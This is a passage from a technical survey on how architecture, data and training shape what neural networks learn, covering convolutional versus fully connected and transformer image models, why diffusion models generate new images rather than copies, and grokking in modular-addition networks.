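So the network learns no better from ordinary images than from rotated ones, and it cannot benefit from information about which pixels are neighbours. The argument holds for any width, depth and activation function, even if training uses momentum, a changing learning rate or a penalty on squared weights.

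A small example from Li and colleagues shows why a fully connected network can need more training data than a convolutional one. Each input has d numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. With fewer than d/2 training examples, there is at least an even chance that the nonzero number in a new input is in a position that was zero in every training example. The new input's inner product with each training example is then zero, and the fully connected network does no better than chance on it, so its overall expected error is at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies a one-pixel filter and sums the outputs computes w(x₁ + … + x_d), where all positions share the single weight w, so one example is enough to give w the right sign.

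Their main theorem uses inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers. The label is yes if the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. To get the error below a certain fixed level, every learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d. Gradient descent on the convolutional network's output layer is enough to train it.

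The d² comes from counting rotations. A learner that treats all rotations alike must use the labels to determine which rotated version of the rule is correct. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, and each label supplies at most one bit of information. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers, d is 1,536 and there are about 1.2 million angles. The convolutional network suits this task unusually well because its design already groups the inputs into the right halves, so it only has to compare two sums of squares.

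Li and colleagues also trained networks to judge which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with ten channels consistently did better than fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer, on both random images and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The rotation argument does not cover Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Reordering the pixels still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with Adam, but this weaker symmetry gives a weaker bound. In one task, the learner must decide whether two white pixels in a row of d pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any learner whose performance does not depend on the order of the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 25%. A suitable convolutional network can learn the rule perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

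### An untrained network that repairs photographs

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, tested what a convolutional architecture contributes when there is no training set. Their network turns a fixed block of random numbers z into an image f_θ(z). Given one damaged image x₀, they started from random weights and used gradient descent to minimize

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

The network had two million weights and could reproduce almost any image, including any damage in it. But it reproduced the photograph's content before the damage, so stopping early gave a cleaner image. With a heavily compressed photograph, the output showed few of the blocky compression marks after 2,400 steps but had reproduced them by 50,000.

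The same network's error fell much faster when it was fitting a photograph, or the photograph with added noise, than when it was fitting pure noise or the photograph with its pixels scrambled. This suggests that patterns typical of photographs have large eigenvalues in the matrix K from the first section, and that patterns typical of noise have small ones.

They scored the restored images by closeness to the originals in decibels, where higher is better. On nine noisy images the method reached 31.0 when its output was averaged over recent steps and two runs. Two established methods that also need no training set reached 31.4 and 30.3. When they enlarged a standard set of small images fourfold, the method scored 29.9, compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on many images.

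The method can also fill in missing pixels. The loss covers only the known pixels, but training also changes the missing ones because they share weights with the known ones, as in matrix completion. With half the pixels missing, the method outperformed a sparse coding method on all 11 test images.

The architecture can also represent the damaged image, so it does not achieve this alone. *DeepRED* (2019) credits the combination of the architecture and early stopping. Ulyanov and colleagues also found that results for filling in large holes were sensitive to the learning rate. Deeper networks did better at this task, and adding skip connections made the results much worse.

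### What skip connections do to the loss landscape

A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers and adds it to their output. Although skip connections hurt in that experiment, they make it possible to train very deep image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss around trained networks to find out why. They trained convolutional networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, both with skip connections (ResNets) and without them.

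From the trained weights θ*, they chose two random directions δ and η and plotted

L(θ* + aδ + bη)

for a range of values of a and b. Such plots can mislead because a ReLU network can compute the same function at different weight scales, and moving a weight by 1 has a larger effect when the weights are small. Li and colleagues therefore scaled each random direction to match the size of the network's filters.

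At 20 layers, the plotted loss landscape looked smooth with or without skip connections. At 56 layers, the network without them had a jagged landscape, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the solution, and the 110-layer version was worse. With skip connections, the low-loss region was about as wide at 110 layers as at 20. Widening the networks also removed the jaggedness. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) plots a similar smoothing in a small fully connected network after adding connections from its hidden units straight to its output.

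The plots suggest why the starting weights matter. Common ways of choosing them give a starting loss below about 2.5. In the smooth landscapes, the bowl-shaped region around the solution extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the deep networks without skip connections, the bowl is shallower, and training probably starts outside it. SGD could not train a 156-layer network that had no skip connections.

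A two-dimensional slice leaves out nearly all of the landscape. Li and colleagues show that the plot's curvature is a weighted average of the curvatures in the full landscape. If a plot curves downwards somewhere, so does the full landscape, but a plot that looks like a bowl only indicates that upward curvature dominates on average. A surface that curves upwards in 99 directions and equally strongly downwards in one would look like a bowl in almost every random slice.

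To check for this, they calculated the strongest upward and downward curvatures of the full landscape. In the regions that looked like bowls, the downward curvature was small. In DenseNet, another network with skip connections, it was less than 1% of the upward curvature over a large region.

Random slices also fail to show the path that training takes. In the runs examined, between 40% and 90% of the movement lay in two dimensions, and a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to them. Networks in flatter regions had lower test error, but this is a correlation across a modest number of networks. The plots are better at explaining why some networks are hard to train than at explaining which solution training will find when several fit the data.

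### Learning local connections from data

Neyshabur separated the effects of local connections and shared weights. He trained each convolutional network alongside a version with local connections but no sharing, and a fully connected version. The deep networks had eight convolutional layers and the shallow ones had one, followed in both cases by two fully connected layers. After 4,000 epochs with altered copies of the images, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

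| Network | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Local connections only | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by between one and four percentage points. Removing local connections as well lowered it by another seven points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one. Local connections therefore account for most of convolution's advantage in these experiments, although the deep fully connected network also had about 75 times as many weights as the deep local one.

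Neyshabur then tried to produce local connections through the training objective. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights is not symmetric under rotation, so the d² bound does not apply. He added this penalty to the loss of the shallow fully connected network and, after each step, set every weight below a threshold to zero. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, almost as high as with built-in local connections.

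The weights that remained formed local filters. The first layer kept fewer nonzero weights than in the version with built-in local connections, and only slightly more than in the convolutional version. The filters also skipped some pixels within a neighbourhood, perhaps because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information. With ordinary SGD, the filters were dense, though nearby weights had similar values.

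The penalty contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way would not change the accuracy, so the local pattern must come from the photographs. The objective and the data replaced the part of the architecture that restricts connections, but they did not replace weight sharing. The method also needed a network with 256 million weights, while the deep convolutional network did better on the same task with 1.45 million.

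### Fully connected networks with more data

Bachmann and colleagues tested how well fully connected networks can perform with more images and without such a penalty. They first trained networks directly on each task, then pretrained larger ones on about 12 million labeled photographs in 11,000 classes before training them further on each task.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
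| Fully connected, task images only | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| The same, with altered copies of the images | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Larger fully connected, pretrained, with altered copies | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, task images only, with altered copies | 93.2% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the pretrained fully connected network outperformed a small convolutional network that had no pretraining. Averaging the fully connected network's predictions over several altered copies of each test image raised its accuracy to 95.5%. On ImageNet, it reached 51.5% with the same kind of averaging, still far behind the ResNet. Part of that gap may come from image size, because the fully connected networks received images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and the ResNet did not.

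Bachmann and colleagues made the altered copies by flipping and cropping images and blending pairs of them. Without these copies, a smaller pretrained network reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10 instead of 91.5%. Random crops move objects around without changing their labels, so the network learns from examples what weight sharing builds into a convolutional network. Some of what the network appears to learn from data is therefore knowledge about images that the researchers put into the training set instead of the architecture.

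The researchers also found that fully connected networks generalized better with larger batches, the opposite of what they report for convolutional networks. The effect of SGD's noise therefore depends on the architecture, so theories of SGD based on fully connected networks may not apply to other architectures. For a given amount of compute, fully connected networks did best with relatively more examples and fewer weights.

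### Convolution against attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch's list using information from every other patch, in proportions computed from the patches' contents. The same weights are applied to every patch, so the design still builds in some knowledge of images, but it does not restrict connections to neighbouring patches.

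*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced this design. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images, vision transformers matched the accuracy of ResNets with a half to a quarter of the computation. ResNets performed better with smaller pretraining sets, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) attributes this advantage to their local connections and shared weights. Many researchers concluded that built-in knowledge helps a network when data are scarce but holds it back when data are plentiful.

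Later results weakened the second half of that conclusion. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that modernized convolutional networks matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size, even after pretraining on a large dataset.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many studies had compared transformers with the original ResNet, a weak opponent by then. They pretrained NFNets, a purely convolutional family designed at about the same time as the first vision transformers, on roughly four billion labeled images. Then they compared the results on ImageNet with published results for transformers. They estimated the pretraining cost of each network in hours on one core of the same type of chip:

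| Network | Type | Core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most once a design is sensible, by which they mean able to represent enough functions and pass gradients stably through its layers. The two kinds of network were not matched exactly, because the transformers used a slightly different set of about three billion images and the NFNets had been optimized for the chip used in the comparison.

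Papers in 2025 still differed on whether transformers outperform convolutional networks. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that modern training procedures bring ResNets to an accuracy similar to that of transformers, while *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* says that transformers commonly win when there are enough data. The comparison at similar compute is stronger evidence, and it shows no clear advantage for either architecture. It covers networks trained on labeled images and judged mainly by accuracy on one test set.

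### Equal accuracy and different solutions

In the table above, NFNet-F7+ gets 9.7% of the test images wrong and ViT-g/14 gets 9.8% wrong. The two networks could disagree on anywhere from 0.1% of the images, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 19.5%, if they never fail on the same image. Test accuracy isn't enough to determine where in this range they fall, and it is even weaker evidence of how much they would disagree on other kinds of images.

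*Computational origins of shape perception* compares convolutional networks and transformers trained on controlled sets of views of objects. Both had the same objective, which depended on the order of the views in time. Convolutional networks learned to recognize shape under nearly all conditions, even when the views varied little, whereas transformers needed varied views. Neither learned shape when the researchers shuffled the order of the views. The architecture affected how much variety the data needed, but both architectures needed data that suited the objective.

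Differences between trained networks can also be larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* reports how well the internal signals of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and of a vision transformer predict human brain responses. On images like those used to fit the predictions, AlexNet did better for lower visual areas and the transformer for higher ones, with differences of up to 10 percentage points of explained variance. On artificial images unlike those, the transformer did better in all of these areas, by up to 25 points. The networks differ in more than their use of convolution, so the test does not show that architecture caused the gap.

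### Comparing networks with the brain

To separate the effects of architecture, objective and training images, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) varied one at a time and measured how well each network's representations (the internal signals it computes for an image) predicted human brain activity. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarizes their results. With matched training, convolutional networks and vision transformers did about equally well in the ventral visual system, the part of the brain most involved in recognizing objects. The choice of training images had a larger effect. The summary also reports that the objective mattered more than the architecture, but that comparison depends on how different the tested objectives and architectures are.

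The objective can matter even when the architecture stays the same. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compares copies of AlexNet with recordings from mice. Copies trained with a contrastive objective, which teaches a network to recognize altered versions of the same image, matched the recordings better than copies trained on labels. The label-trained copies still matched less well when given the same altered images, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the objective. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, vary the model, its training and its data separately within one family of vision transformers. This design can separate the effects of those three factors, but it cannot compare attention with convolution.

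Architecture also has an effect before any training. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss a study in which the structure of convolutional networks alone helped explain their resemblance to the brain. But when Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans, the networks did not fully capture the higher stages of visual processing, whatever their architecture or training.

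Similar brain scores are weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the internal dimensions the networks shared were also the ones that best matched the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to brain activity. Two networks could therefore differ in all their other dimensions and still receive nearly the same score.

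### The claim that large models converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, architecture should have less influence on a network's internal representation as models improve. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that early support came from similarity scores that rose as models became more capable.

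Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater depth or width can by itself raise scores of similarity between two models' representations. They corrected for this by comparing each score with its value after random shuffling, which breaks the real correspondence between the two sets of representations. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed about which inputs are most similar, even between different types of input, but did not show the same agreement about the distances between nearby inputs.

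If one model places three images at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 10, each image has the same nearest neighbour in both models. But the distance between the second and third images is twice the distance between the first and second images in the first model, and nine times that distance in the second. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

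*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible meanings of "the same representation" from weak to strong. The convergence claim uses the strongest meaning, but the evidence for it, the overlap between neighbours, supports only one of the weakest. Because this evidence also fits much weaker claims, it does not establish that architecture stops mattering in large models. Two networks that agree about neighbours on one set of images may also still respond differently to unfamiliar images, where AlexNet and the vision transformer differed most.

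## Image generators that should copy their training data and do not

For the classifiers in the previous section, many different functions fit the training images and score equally well on the objective. Diffusion models, which generate images, by contrast have an objective with a single best function for any given training set. A model that computed this function would output only copies of its training images, but most of the images diffusion models produce are new. Some researchers attribute this to the architecture, others to the statistics of the training images, and others to training that ends before copying begins.

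### How a diffusion model makes an image

During training, a program takes an image x, shrinks its pixel values by a factor s, and adds random noise of size σ:

z = s x + σε, with s² + σ² = 1

Here ε is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers. At σ = 0 the result is the original image, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z and σ and outputs a guess f(z, σ) at the clean image. Training minimizes the average of

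‖f(z, σ) − x‖²

over the training images, the noise levels and the random noise.

To generate an image, the program starts with z as pure noise and computes the network's guess. It moves z a small way towards the guess, lowers σ slightly, and repeats until no noise is left. Many papers describe the same process using the score, the direction in which a small change to z raises its probability fastest. The best guess and the score can each be computed from the other, since the score equals (s f(z, σ) − z)/σ².

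### Why the best possible network only copies

We can derive the function that minimizes this objective on a finite training set in four steps.

1. Any of the training images could have produced a given noisy image z. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the source.
2. If the source was xᵢ, the added noise was z − s xᵢ. The probability density of that noise is proportional to exp(−‖z − s xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).
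3. The best guess is therefore f*(z, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are proportional to these densities and add up to 1.
4. As σ falls, dividing by σ² magnifies the differences in distance, until the nearest training image has nearly all the weight.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2. As the noise level σ falls, the weight on white rises from 55% at σ = 0.9 to 80% at σ = 0.5 and 99.99% at σ = 0.2. During generation, each step towards white also raises the weight on white at the next step, so the process ends at a training image. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this outcome can be avoided only if the training set grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

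The noise can turn an image into any z, so the objective covers every possible input, and no other function does equally well. A model that generates something new has not reached the minimum of its objective. Some models come close to that minimum. Diffusion models trained on few images copy them, and Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which large systems such as Stable Diffusion reproduced part of their training data.

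### The best function that a convolutional network can compute

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that convolutional networks miss the minimum because their architecture excludes it. They consider the two constraints that convolution imposes, locality (each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it) and translation equivariance (shifting the input shifts the output equally). For each constraint, they derived the function with the lowest loss among all those that satisfy it:

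| Constraint | What the guess at a pixel averages | What the weights compare | What the process generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same pixel in every training image | Whole images | Training images |
| Equivariance | The same pixel in every shifted copy of every training image | Whole images | Shifted training images |
| Locality | The same pixel in every training image | Patches at the same position | Mosaics of patches that keep their original positions |
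| Both | The central pixel of every training patch | Patches from any position | Mosaics of patches from any position |

With both constraints, the guess at pixel q is

f_q(z, σ) = Σ w_p c_p, with w_p proportional to exp(−‖z_q − s p‖²/(2σ²))

where p runs over all patches in the training images, c_p is the central pixel of p, and z_q is the patch of z around q. The formula is the same as before, except that each pixel now has its own set of weights. Distant parts of the image can therefore settle on different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

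The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Without constraints, the weights depend on the sum of all the pixels in z, so every pixel receives the same guess and the result is all black or all white. With 3-by-3 patches, each pixel's guess depends on the sum of only the nine pixels in its patch. If the image wraps around at its edges, the theorem allows any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its 3-by-3 patch.

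Vertical stripes two or more pixels wide meet this condition, since at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre. In an image 32 pixels wide, we can freely choose the colour of each of the 16 column pairs, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 images. Doubling the width gives more than four billion images from the same two training images.

### Predicting individual images

The formula needs the training images but no trained network. Kamb and Ganguli tested it by giving it and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They used two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net (a network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again). They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than a constant. In their summary, they report a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each of four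 datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing, and faces). Some medians in the detailed results are lower, down to 0.89.

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula often produced the same trousers. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so changes in one part of the picture do not depend on how many legs have formed elsewhere.

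Changing the borders tests the architecture more directly. Convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros, and the zeros in a patch indicate how close it is to the edge. The formula for such networks compares edge patches only with other edge patches. When Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets on MNIST with borders that wrap around, the outputs looked more like textures than digits, as the formula for wrapped borders predicts.

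However, the architecture does not determine the patch width the formula needs at each noise level, so Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it to the trained networks. The calibrated width starts large and shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. In their ResNet, the output at a pixel could depend on at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, but in their U-Net it could depend on the whole image. The U-Net's architecture therefore does not explain why the network uses narrow patches.

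On faces, the U-Net's outputs matched the formula with only the locality constraint better than the formula with both constraints. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that dataset, and the U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position. The ResNet cannot do this, and its faces had less structure.

Attention violates locality, but Kamb and Ganguli applied the unchanged formula to a published U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² over 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the unconstrained formula. In many cases, the network's output looked like a coherent object cut out of the formula's mosaic. The theory does not explain how attention produces these coherent objects.

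Other work also points to locality. *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) gives an example in which each output pixel of a two-layer convolutional network depended on a 9-by-9 patch, and the generated images appeared to have only short-range correlations. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Niedoba and colleagues found that different trained networks depart from the ideal function substantially and in similar ways, and that averages over patches come closer to the networks' outputs than the ideal function does over a wide range of noise levels. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (2026), Neogi and Iqbal used locality and equivariance to predict how the statistical dependence between distant pixels grows during generation. Their predictions matched simple convolutional networks trained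 on a toy dataset and on MNIST.

### Locality that comes from the images

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, accept that trained networks behave locally but dispute the cause. Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among linear functions. It splits the image into principal components, the independent patterns of variation in the training set, and shrinks each one by the factor

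SNR/(SNR + 1)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the component divided by the variance of the noise. Components that stand out from the noise pass through almost unchanged.

An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how locality arises. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their principal components are their sum and difference, which have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 when scaled to unit length. If the noise has variance 1, the filter estimates the left pixel as 0.37 times the noisy left pixel plus 0.28 times the noisy right one. If the noise has variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the noisy left pixel is already accurate and the right one adds little. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the right pixel would have no effect at any noise level. In natural photographs, nearby pixels correlate most, so the filter relies on a neighbourhood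 that shrinks as the noise falls, as the trained networks do.

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar response patterns, and both patterns resembled the Wiener filter's, even though the transformer's attention layers have no preference for nearby patches. On centred, equally scaled faces, the pattern depended on the pixel's position and could extend from one eye to the other.

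They also added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training image, always in the same place but in a random colour, which made the pixels under the letter correlate with each other. They then trained a new U-Net on the edited images. At low noise levels, its response pattern took the shape of the W. A convolutional network can therefore learn to depend on distant pixels when they are correlated in the training data.

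This led them to a formula similar to that of Kamb and Ganguli, but with a different way of choosing the pixels to compare. For each output pixel, it uses the input pixels whose weight in the Wiener filter is at least 2% of the largest weight. Nothing is fitted to a trained network, although the 2% threshold is a choice. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) treats this formula as a special case of a common framework for such models. Lukoianov and colleagues compared several formulas with a U-Net without attention and reported the average r²:

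| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained formula | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores far lower here than in their own tests, but the two sets of results are not on the same scale. Even a second copy of the network scores only 0.85 on CIFAR-10, less than the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli report for their formula with a U-Net. Within the table, where the comparison is fairer, the formula based on image statistics is the best formula on all three datasets, though it scores well below the second network on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Lukoianov and colleagues also found that adding translation equivariance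 to their formula did not improve it.

In the revised summary of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture mainly captures locality already present in the data. The W experiment supports this for U-Nets, but image statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because without any constraint, the best function for the same images copies them. The Wiener filter is optimal only among linear functions, and a U-Net can compute many others, so something must keep it from going on to copy the training images.

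Lukoianov and colleagues point to gaps in the training inputs. When σ is small, the noisy copies of each training image fill only a small region around it. A slightly noisy version of a new image lies outside all these regions, where training hardly constrains the network. There, the ideal function returns the nearest training image, while trained networks keep most of the new image's coarse structure. In theory the objective has a single minimizer, but over a realistic number of noise samples many functions have nearly the same loss, so the network's inductive bias helps determine which one training finds.

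There is also evidence that this bias does not simply follow the data. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) describes a U-Net trained on pictures of disks that varied in position, size and brightness. Five directions of change are enough to describe small differences between such pictures. The network did not fully use this structure and removed slight noise less well than an optimal method would. The researchers conclude that these networks favour wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, which suits photographs better than disks.

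### Copying starts later with more images

Bonnaire and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how long training lasts. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and checked the generated images for copies as training went on. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as its second nearest.

With a network of four million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps of SGD, whatever the number of training images. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, which works out to 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. Between these two times, the network generates good images that are not copies, and this window widens as the training set grows. With 32,768 images, the loss on new images was still close to the training loss after 11 million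 steps.

Copying starts later with a larger training set, and not only because each image appears less often. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that all the networks saw each image equally often, the time until copying still grew in proportion to the number of images.

They suggest that the ideal score has a smooth part, which is close to the score of the full population of images, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training set. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first. The network in *Deep Image Prior*, discussed in the previous section, likewise reproduced a photograph's content before its damage. Bonnaire and colleagues analyzed this order of learning in a two-layer network with random, fixed hidden units. As in the lazy regime, its training speeds are the eigenvalues of a fixed matrix. These fall into a group of large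 eigenvalues, which do not depend on the number of images and produce generalization, and a group of small ones, which produce copying on a timescale that grows with the number of images.

Architecture still matters in this account. Doubling the width of the U-Net halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. Once the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the ideal score, and even endless training will not make it copy. In the two-layer model, this happens when there are more images than hidden units. Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish this architectural protection against copying from the protection that early stopping provides.

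These results limit Kamb and Ganguli's explanation. The U-Nets that Bonnaire and colleagues trained on few images eventually copied them, so the architecture did not rule out copying. For such networks, a formula based on small patches probably describes a stage of training rather than its end point. The experiments used networks with one to 16 million weights, trained with SGD. Most diffusion models use Adam, and in tests on synthetic data both times were much shorter with Adam.

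### Shallow networks that fit every noisy example

Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, studied networks whose behavior early stopping cannot explain. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and a skip connection. Each network maps a finite set of noisy copies exactly to the clean training points, using the smallest possible sum of squared weights in the hidden units. The theory assumes low noise and requires an exact fit throughout a small ball of radius ρ around each training point.

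When the training points are the origin and a set of points at right angles to one another, the solution has an exact formula that treats each direction separately. For the training points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with ρ = 0.1, each coordinate z becomes (z − 0.1)/0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. The input (0.8, 0.7) becomes (0.875, 0.75), and repeating the step leads to (1, 1), which is the sum of two training points but is not in the training set. At low noise, the ideal function would move the same input to (1, 0), the nearest training point.

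In general, the stable end points at a fixed noise level are the corners of a box. Each corner is the sum of a subset of the training points, so 29 training points besides the origin give 2²⁹ corners, or more than 500 million. In ordinary generation, the noise level falls as the process runs, so the process can stop before it reaches a corner, at another point on the surface of the box.

Zeno and colleagues trained such networks on points in 30 dimensions and generated 500 samples. Training points were the most common result, so these models do memorize, but many samples ended near sums of training points or on the surface of the box. Copying became less common with more training points. The objective also affected which kinds of new points appeared. With ordinary Adam training and no weight penalty, samples ended only at training points or on the surface of the box. With the penalty, sums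 appeared as well.

A model can therefore reach zero loss on a finite set of noisy copies without reproducing its training images. Kamb and Ganguli argue that a model must fall short of the minimum loss to produce new images, but their argument applies to the loss averaged over all possible noise. Real training draws new noise at every step, which puts it between these two cases. Zeno and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a full ball around every point is unrealistic when there are fewer noisy copies than dimensions, and deep networks may behave differently.

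### How to separate the explanations

The studies changed different things in their main experiments:

| Study | Architecture | Image statistics | Number of images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | ResNet, U-Net, U-Net with attention | Four datasets | Not varied separately | Not varied |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | U-Net, transformer | Five datasets and the planted W | Not varied separately | Not varied |
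| Bonnaire and colleagues | Width of a U-Net | Faces, synthetic data | Varied | Varied |

An experiment to separate the explanations would vary all of these together. It would train a convolutional network with a small field of view, a U-Net whose view covers the whole image, and a transformer. Each would train on two versions of the same images, one normal and one with every image's pixels scrambled in the same way. Scrambling preserves every correlation but moves the correlated pixels apart. The experiment would repeat this with training sets of several sizes, continue training long past the point where copying normally begins, and record copying and response patterns throughout.

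If the architecture prevents copying, the network with the small field of view should keep producing mosaics long after the other two start copying. If training time determines whether a network copies, all three should eventually copy, but take longer when there are more training images. If the response patterns come from the data, the patterns in the U-Net and the transformer should follow the scrambled pixels to their new positions, while a bias towards nearby pixels would limit this shift.

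Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Existing results show that U-Nets can learn nonlocal patterns and can copy a small training set if trained long enough. No comparable result shows when a transformer or a network with a small field of view starts to copy. The patch width that Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate would be worth measuring during such a run, because their formula becomes the copying formula as the patches grow to cover the whole image. If the width increases as copying begins, the explanations based on locality and on training time would describe the same process.

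## Modular addition: one task, two algorithms

A small network trained on modular addition is simple enough that researchers can read much of its algorithm from its weights, whereas with image generators they have to infer what the network does from its images and how those change with the input. Modular addition wraps around like a clock. With a modulus of 59, 50 + 20 gives 70 − 59 = 11. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 58, so researchers can check a network on all 59² = 3,481 pairs.

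The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 12 comes after 11. Each symbol has a list of learned weights called its embedding. The network outputs a number, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers, and predicts the answer with the largest logit. Because we understand the task completely, we can write down candidate algorithms and compare them with the weights.

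### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained on small datasets of this kind could go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had fitted the training data. The paper called this delayed generalization grokking. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before they generalized.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those sums, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

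The change inside the network was more gradual. The trained network relied on waves of five frequencies, and removing them reduced its accuracy to chance. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only these frequencies kept and with only these removed, and both measures changed steadily before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorized the training sums and then built up the general mechanism. Test accuracy jumped in the last phase, when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorized part.

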